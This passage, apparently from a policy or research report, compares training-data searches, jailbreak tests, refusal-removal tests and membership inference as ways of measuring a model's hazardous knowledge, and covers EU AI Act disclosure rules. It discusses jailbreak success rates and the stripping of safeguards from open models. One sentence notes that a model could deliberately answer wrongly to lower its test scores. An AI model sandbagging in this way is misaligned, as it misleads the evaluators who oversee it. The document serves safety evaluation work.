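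This weakens half of the second premise. The answers a skilled tester gets from a frontier model in late 2026 are probably close to the best the model can give, at least on recall questions. The jailbreak tax may still be substantial for longer work, since a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task showed an average loss of 40%. Even without any tax, a model can give a confident but wrong answer about something it never learned properly.

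Graders also make errors. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the widely used graders based on GPT-4 overstated success by 27% on average compared with human judgments. One grader counted a reply about attacks on the internet as a success when the request concerned physical assault. The team classifies each reply as a refusal, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful, and only a successful reply is evidence that the model has the knowledge. Their own grader identifies incorrect replies by comparing each reply with a reference answer. But GPT-3.5 helped to write the reference answers, so the grader could mark a correct reply as wrong when the reference is mistaken.

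*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger discrepancy. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when every reply without a common refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. The researchers also read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

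The number of attempts also affects the results. One attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 after Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts each was allowed and how the attempts were organised. They also sent one model 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, but the stricter grader found a successful reply for only half of them. The researchers tested few requests and did not repeat the whole experiment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. They caution that these results are not direct evidence of what a model's weights retain.

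### What a search adds

The third premise, that a model's behaviour cannot change the result of a search, is true. Developers finish the corpus before anyone tests the model, so its contents are the same whether the model later refuses, lies or pretends to be ignorant. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a trial search of a private dataset whose stated aim was to find out how far a model "has access to dangerous knowledge". The evaluators never queried the model.

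A search of the training data shows what a model had the opportunity to learn, which may differ from what it knows. The model may not have learned a document in the corpus, and it can reach a conclusion that no document contains. A search mostly misses documents because of their wording, while a jailbreak test mostly fails because the model refuses to answer. Because these weaknesses are unrelated, using both methods is more informative than repeating one.

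Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model learned a sensitive fact from one document or that the corpus never contained it. Suppose also that a corpus search would miss the document 40% of the time if it were there, and that a jailbreak test would fail 70% of the time if the model knew the fact. After a failed jailbreak test alone, the chance that the model knows the fact is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 41%. If the search also finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 1) = 22%. This calculation assumes that the model could not have inferred the fact. If it could have, an empty search is much less reassuring.

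### Four combinations of evidence

In the table below, an answer means a correct one, whether the tester obtained it with a jailbreak or a plain question.

| Content in corpus | Model answers | Safety reading | Sensible next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found | Yes | The model has the knowledge, and at least one tester could get it. | Strengthen refusals or restrict access now. Leave the documents out of the next corpus and check whether the new model still answers. |
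| Found | No | A refusal may be hiding the knowledge, or the model may never have learned it. | Test a version without refusal training, and do so before releasing the weights. |
| Not found | Yes | The search missed the source, or the model inferred the answer or looked it up. | Switch off tools and search for paraphrases and translations. If nothing turns up, do not rely on filtering. |
| Not found | No | This is the most reassuring combination, although both methods may have missed something. | Measure how often the search misses known documents, and repeat the test with a more skilled tester. |

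Rathi and Radford trained two small models to refuse health questions. Their refusals read much alike, but the model that had trained on medical text belongs in the second row and the one trained on filtered data belongs in the fourth.

The second row is the easiest to misread, because a refusal looks like success. If the model stays on the developer's servers, this misreading may do little harm, since the developer can monitor requests and fix a weakness later. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and anyone can try to undo the refusal training. It is prudent to assume that the model knows the content until a test without refusals suggests otherwise.

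In the third row, the developer is often right to search harder, because an exact search misses many paraphrases. But no search will find a source if the model worked the answer out. In related work on biology, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from CITP, a Princeton research centre, reports that models of DNA and proteins may retain harmful knowledge even after developers have filtered dangerous pathogens out of their training data, and that common techniques can recover it. Those models read genetic sequences, not prose, so the result may not carry over to language models.

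Even in the first row, the model may be able to work out what the deleted documents stated, so the suggested next step includes testing the new model.

### Objections

Searching training data cannot detect a model's ability to make inferences, use tools or apply practical skills, and a better index would not change this. A search is still useful for details that nobody could deduce. For other capabilities, a developer should give little weight to a search that finds nothing and should test the capability directly.

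A model may not have learned content that is in its training corpus. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the relationship between the contents of training data and a model's capabilities is "not yet fully understood". Conversely, EleutherAI asserts that large models can learn effectively from only a few loosely related documents, though its trial did not test this.

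A match in the training data should therefore count as a reason to test the model. The number of copies helps determine how urgent the test is, since a model is more likely to have learned a fact that appears in 500 independent documents than one that appears in a single footnote. Treating every match as proof of knowledge would make almost any large model look dangerous, because trillions of words of web text contain something on nearly every subject.

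Jailbreak tests also have the advantage of testing the model as people use it, refusals included. Someone who cannot get past the refusals gains nothing from the knowledge the model withholds, and a cost of more than $14,000 will deter many attackers. This is a good reason to keep running jailbreak tests on closed models, and a corpus search cannot replace them. The argument is weaker for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues observe that most current safeguards suppress knowledge instead of removing it, and that this can work only while the developer controls how people use the model. The argument also weakens over time, because safeguards that hold now have been tested only against existing attacks.

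### If the content was already public

The most difficult objection is that a model may add very little risk by repeating a hazardous passage that a search finds in its training data, because most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone with a browser could read it. Nikolić and colleagues raise the same issue about jailbreaks, citing earlier work that argued it is often unclear whether someone could have got the same help from an internet search.

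The relevant measure is added risk, which is how much more a person could do with the model than with a search engine, a library and some time. Neither a corpus search nor a jailbreak test measures this. Measuring it requires an experiment in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model and others attempt it without.

There are good reasons to think that the difference is often more than zero. A web page helps only someone who finds it, recognises that it matters and understands it. A model can gather details from scattered pages, explain them to a beginner, adapt them to the available equipment and help when something goes wrong. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* says AISI found that models can write laboratory protocols that work in practice, and can be up to 90% more effective than human experts at troubleshooting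 experiments. These results concern help that no single page provides, but they do not measure added risk directly. They compare models with experts, whereas a direct measure would compare beginners who have a model with beginners who have a search engine.

Training data also varies in how public it is. A web archive can preserve pages that their owners have since taken down. A person's address on one forgotten page is technically public, but a model that gives it to anyone who asks harms that person in a new way. Post-training examples that a developer commissioned may never have been public.

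A search can help estimate the added risk because it shows where and how often the content appeared. If thousands of ordinary pages explain a procedure, removing it from one model would protect hardly anyone. If the only source is an appendix to an obscure report, the model could make the procedure much easier to find. However, a model is least likely to have learned rare content, so a match is often the weakest evidence of learning in the cases where the model could add the most risk. An auditor who finds a rare passage should test whether the model has learned its content before deciding how much it matters.

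### Measuring knowledge without a jailbreak

Evaluators can also investigate what a model knows without having to overcome its refusals. The methods are suited to different questions, and much of the disagreement about which is best can be resolved by specifying the question.

| Method | Question it answers best |
| --- | --- |
| Jailbreak test | Can someone with this much skill, time and money get the content from the released system? |
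| Test of the base model | What did the model learn in pretraining? |
| Test of a version without refusal training | What could a user get if the refusals failed? |
| Plain knowledge questions | How much does the model know about the surrounding subject? |
| Corpus search | Which documents could have taught the model this, and could the developer remove them? |

A base model, which the developer has not yet turned into an assistant, has usually had no training in refusal, so a failure to answer is more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes tests straight after pretraining, after post-training, and after further training on harmless mathematics. Base models continue text and may not respond to a question, so the researchers gave them openings to complete. An unsuitable opening can still fail to bring out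 knowledge that a base model has, and testing the base model misses anything it learns later.

Removing the refusals from a finished assistant avoids that problem. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this with the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated what each model could contribute to harm as

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on proxy questions × share of dangerous requests it complies with

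The safety gap is the difference in this figure between a model without its safeguards and the released version. The Llama models' accuracy on the biology part of WMDP ranged from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance rose from less than 5% for most models to as much as 95%. A model with 85% accuracy would go from about 0.04 to 0.81. For most of the released versions, the figure stayed below 0.05 at every size, so testing only those versions would not have revealed that the underlying knowledge increased with model size.

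The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless proxies, so it may overstate the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Removing refusals can also damage a model. One of their methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another left it almost unchanged. An evaluator who used only the more damaging method could underestimate what the original model knows.

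Plain knowledge questions are the easiest test to run, and harmless ones rarely trigger a refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues could score even a model that would have refused, by comparing the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and counting the most probable letter as its answer. But models can raise their WMDP scores with test-taking tricks. The smallest Llama model scored 55%, about what larger models scored in *Deep Ignorance* when they saw the options without the questions. Multiple-choice questions also require only that a model recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one.

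*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, also from FAR.AI, shows how knowledge questions and compliance tests can be combined. In its example, the researchers asked four models, now about two years old, harmless chemistry questions from WMDP, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
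| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Three models look equally safe when judged by compliance alone, but o1 scored higher on knowledge than the other two and would become much more dangerous if its weights leaked. FAR.AI chose its thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance only for illustration. In the same article, it reviewed the safety reports for seven leading models and systems of that period and found OpenAI's report on o1 the most open about tests both with and without safeguards.

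Unless a model's weights are public, usually only its developer can test the base model or a version without refusals. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions, which would also let them measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks directly. With that access, a test without refusals is better evidence of knowledge than a corpus search, because it measures what the model learned, while a search shows only what it could have learned. A search still has two advantages. First, a model could lower its score on any test of its output by deliberately giving wrong answers, but this would not affect a search of the corpus. Second, a search can help a developer identify what to leave out of future training data, which a test that reveals dangerous knowledge does not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends attributing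 risky capabilities to particular training examples for this reason, but warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error.

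## Checking training data that is not public

Every corpus search described so far requires access to the training data, and the developers of the most capable models keep theirs secret. Barmina and colleagues needed models whose complete training data they could index, which ruled out most open-weight models (those that anyone can download). Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lists the privacy of people who appear in the data, the security of the system and the commercial value of the data.

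Outsiders can ask the developer to search the corpus, or they can search other text that probably overlaps with it. They can also guess what a model trained on from its answers, though not very reliably.

### A search that the data's owner runs

EleutherAI tried the cooperative approach with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. Bejan and Huebner described the trial in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, published on 31 October 2024. According to OpenMined's version of the account, the trial was meant to test whether an outside evaluator could check a private dataset for dangerous knowledge without being able to read it.

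EleutherAI played the developer. Its dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages, but also a private collection from the UK AI Security Institute with many documents about three organisms. These were harmless or fairly mild stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which rarely harms healthy adults. The search went as follows:

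1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real documents but none of their contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could ask for changes before approving it.
4. The approved program ran on the real documents, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and gave the evaluator a summary, without the documents themselves.

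The program used TF-IDF, the keyword formula described earlier, and flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI measured its precision, which is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and its recall, which is the share of all relevant documents in the dataset that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of dataset returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
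| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |

The search for "subtilis" did best, probably because writers use few other names for the bacterium. About eight in nine documents that the RSV search returned were irrelevant, and the influenza search missed 43% of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about commercial products and reagents, so missing some of them may not have mattered much.

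These percentages are based on small numbers of documents. In a dataset of 200,000 documents, 0.03% is about 60, so the RSV search found roughly seven of the 11 relevant documents. Finding one more would have raised its recall by about nine percentage points. The dataset also contained more text about the organisms than a normal web corpus would. In a normal corpus, a much smaller share of the documents would be relevant, and precision would probably be lower.

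Recall matters more than precision here, because a missed document could be the model's only source for a hazardous fact, while an irrelevant one takes only a few minutes to read. EleutherAI only wanted to know whether the dataset covered each organism. One relevant hit is enough to show that it did, so a recall of 0.57 is adequate when a corpus contains twenty relevant documents. If it contains only one, the search has a 43% chance of missing it, which would wrongly suggest that the organism isn't covered.

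EleutherAI could calculate recall because it already knew which documents were relevant, but an auditor of a secret corpus would not know this. EleutherAI therefore recommends that evaluators measure how well a search works before they submit it, which they could do on a public corpus with known documents added.

### Whether the developer searched the right data

More seriously, the trial did not show how to prove that the search ran as agreed on the data the developer promised. A dishonest developer could run it on a cleaned copy, leave out the post-training data or alter the summary. EleutherAI was a partner in the trial and had no reason to cheat, so the trial did not test this case. EleutherAI lists verification among the improvements still needed.

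Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of computer hardware, may be part of the solution. In a properly working enclave, even the machine's owner cannot see what a program is processing, and the hardware can produce a signed record of which program ran. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes using enclaves to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses.

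That evaluation tested a model but did not search its training data. A similar search would need one more step. Before training, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the corpus, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The enclave would recalculate the hash before searching. A match would show that the corpus was the same one the developer had hashed, but not that the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else.

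The evaluator also has reason to keep its search secret. In EleutherAI's trial, the data's owner read the search program. A real developer that did so would learn which topics worried the evaluator, and could clean up those topics and neglect others. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem. An enclave could hide the search from the developer, but then nobody at the company could check that the program was not copying out private documents. The developer would probably have to restrict the program's output, for example to a few numbers.

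### Searching the web instead

If a developer refuses to cooperate, an outsider can search text that the corpus probably contains. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, used a 10-terabyte snapshot of the public web, with pages up to March 2022. They gave 3,696 ordinary writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each answer, they calculated the share of characters in passages of at least 50 characters that appear verbatim in the snapshot.

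The average was between 7% and 15% for most models. Gemini models had the lowest averages and Claude 3 Opus had the highest, at just over 15%. Fifty characters is about nine words, so some of these matches were stock phrases. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

Two comparisons suggest that memorisation explains part of the overlap. When people wrote short stories or explanations in response to the same prompts, at least half of their texts had no overlap of this length. The models' news articles also overlapped with the snapshot almost twice as much when they covered events from before the training data ended as when they covered later events. The second comparison resembles a matched comparison, although articles about later events may also use newer vocabulary.

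Aerni and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much training text the models reproduced, because the models may have trained on newer pages and private sources that the snapshot lacks. For sensitive content, however, a snapshot can both omit training data, such as a licensed database from which a model learned a fact, and include hazardous pages that the developer removed before training. An auditor who found those pages in the snapshot could wrongly conclude that the model had trained on them.

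A web snapshot is most useful when a model has produced a long, distinctive passage. If the passage appears on an old web page, the model probably trained on that page or a copy of it. But the presence of documents on a dangerous subject in the snapshot is weak evidence of what a particular model trained on.

### Guessing membership from behaviour

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a text was in a model's training data from how the model responds to it. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text, because models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. Some text is easy to predict even without training on it, so more refined methods correct for this by comparing the model with a second model or a compression program, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2. Another method uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

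Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen text from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across the whole Pile, the best method scored 0.558 on the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Computer code was the only type of text on which any method scored above 0.6.

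Duan and colleagues suggest two main reasons. First, a large model usually trains on each document only about once, among a vast number of others, so one document may leave little trace. Second, unseen text has a lot in common with training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in their unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, often using members from before a model's cut-off date and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues showed how much the choice of non-members matters by applying the same method, which uses a second model for comparison, to three sets of unseen Wikipedia passages. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter model:

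| Non-members | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Passages from the Pile's own test set | 0.579 |
| Test-set passages with little text in common with the training data | 0.677 |
| Articles created from August 2023 onwards | 0.796 |

The members in the last comparison came from before March 2020, so the method could succeed partly by detecting newer subjects and vocabulary in the non-members. The Wikipedia controls in the earlier matched comparison were also newer than the members, though by much less, so the same bias could cause some false claims of memorisation there.

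Small changes in wording also make these methods fail. Duan and colleagues set a threshold at which the same method wrongly flagged 10% of unseen passages as training data. When they replaced one token in each training passage with a random token, it flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, it flagged 4.0% of passages from scientific papers and 8.2% of those from Wikipedia. In both cases, the method flagged altered training text less often than text the model had never seen. An auditor who knows a sensitive fact but not the exact wording of its source could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fact was not in the training data.

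Stronger methods give only limited improvement. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to a billion parameters. The method requires training many extra models for comparison, which would be too expensive for a frontier model, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

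Membership inference is more promising for large collections. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that it works only when many documents are tested together, because weak signals from individual paragraphs can add up. An auditor might therefore be able to tell whether a model trained on a journal's whole archive, but not whether it trained on one hazardous article. The auditor would still need comparable articles that the model had not seen.

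Most of these methods need the model's exact probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs only the model's written output. It gives the model the first half of a text, collects 50 or 100 attempts at the rest, and measures how much of the real ending each attempt reproduces in matching runs of words. It then combines the scores, for example by taking the highest. A high result suggests the text was in the training data.

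Its success also depends heavily on the test. On GPT-4o, it scored an AUC of 0.83 when the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after March 2024. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder test from old and new versions of the same articles, so that the subjects matched. The score fell to 0.55, barely better than chance. Both tests also assume that GPT-4o trained on the old articles, which is likely, but only OpenAI can confirm it.

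The method worked better on post-training data. It scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on TÜLU, a family of open models, but the members and non-members came from different datasets, so differences in style may have raised the scores. The method could help an auditor who suspects that a developer used a particular set of sensitive examples in post-training.

The method is also unreliable when a chat model refuses to continue a hazardous text, because the output will not resemble the real ending and the text will be scored as unseen. For sensitive content, membership inference from written output therefore depends, like a jailbreak test, on whether the model refuses. Searching an indexed corpus avoids this problem, and as Barmina and colleagues point out, its matches are verified occurrences rather than estimates.

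### What developers disclose

Developers sometimes describe their filtering, but outsiders can seldom check the descriptions. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss, described earlier, is fairly specific about the kinds of text the company removed, but outsiders cannot use it to find out whether a particular document remained in the training data. Casper and colleagues noted that developers often do not even disclose how much data they removed.

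The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what to include. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

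The summary has to cover every stage of training, but in little detail. These are the parts most relevant to sensitive content:

| Subject | What the provider must publish | Use for a question about one sensitive topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | None |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type | Outsiders may be able to search the dataset themselves |
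| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content | Can show that the provider used a large specialist site, but not which pages |
| Latest data | The month and year of the last collection | Helps in choosing text the model cannot have seen |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the provider removed it | Very little, since hazardous scientific text is often legal |

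A provider can fill in every part correctly without revealing whether its corpus contains any document about a given pathogen. The list of websites leaves out 90% of domains, and an obscure hazardous document is quite likely to come from one of those. Small companies can list even fewer domains. The Commission also states that the AI Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a provider used specific content. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

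Compliance was incomplete when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published a preliminary assessment, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, on 7 August 2026. It reports that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said that they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but did not specify the version. Outsiders can search some versions of Common Crawl, but they need to know which one a model was trained on.

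Several summaries were vague about filtering. AIAL quotes Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which does not establish whether the company used it for the model in question. The summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was publishing summaries to comply with the Act.

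The AI Office's other powers could be more useful than the public summaries. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties to address risks such as biological and chemical harm. The Office could, in principle, ask such a provider how it filtered text on one dangerous topic and how many documents the filter removed. The answer would be more informative than a public summary, but checking it would still require access to the corpus.

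### Who should be able to search

Letting anyone search developers' training data would be the simplest way to check their claims about it. Outsiders could test a company's statement that it had removed hazardous biology, and people could find out whether a model was trained on their personal details. But the same tool would help someone looking for hazardous instructions or another person's address.

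A search tool adds less risk when the training data is already public. Anyone can download the corpus of a fully open model and, with a large server, index it in days or weeks, so closing the public search service would inconvenience casual users more than determined ones. Opening a secret corpus to public search would create a new risk, because it may include licensed documents, conversations with users and other material that nobody outside the company can obtain.

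The results of a harm scan could be more dangerous to publish than a search tool. To find a hazardous document by ordinary search, a person needs some idea of what it contains. They would not need this if they had a list of the documents that a classifier rated most severe. Even a fully open developer therefore has reason to publish only the scan's totals and share the list with a small number of auditors.

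Limiting answers to counts protects the documents, but a count can be badly wrong if nobody reads them. In EleutherAI's trial, the count for RSV would have been about 60, but only about seven of those documents were relevant. Someone trustworthy at the company, or at an outside body legally bound to confidentiality, therefore has to read at least a sample. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could sometimes release a small sample to the evaluator.

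Counts can also reveal private information, because someone allowed to ask unlimited questions about exact phrases could learn details about a person without reading a document. A service can reduce this risk by limiting the number of questions, keeping a record of them and reporting any count below ten as "fewer than ten". But a hazardous fact may appear in only two or three documents, and "fewer than ten" would not show whether it appears at all.

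The public and auditors need different levels of access. Approximate counts are enough for the public to see whether a subject is common in a corpus. An auditor checking for rare hazardous documents needs exact counts and permission to read some of the matches, under supervision and with a record of every search. This would let outsiders hold the developer to account almost as well as an open corpus would, at much lower risk, if they could also verify which data the developer had let them search.
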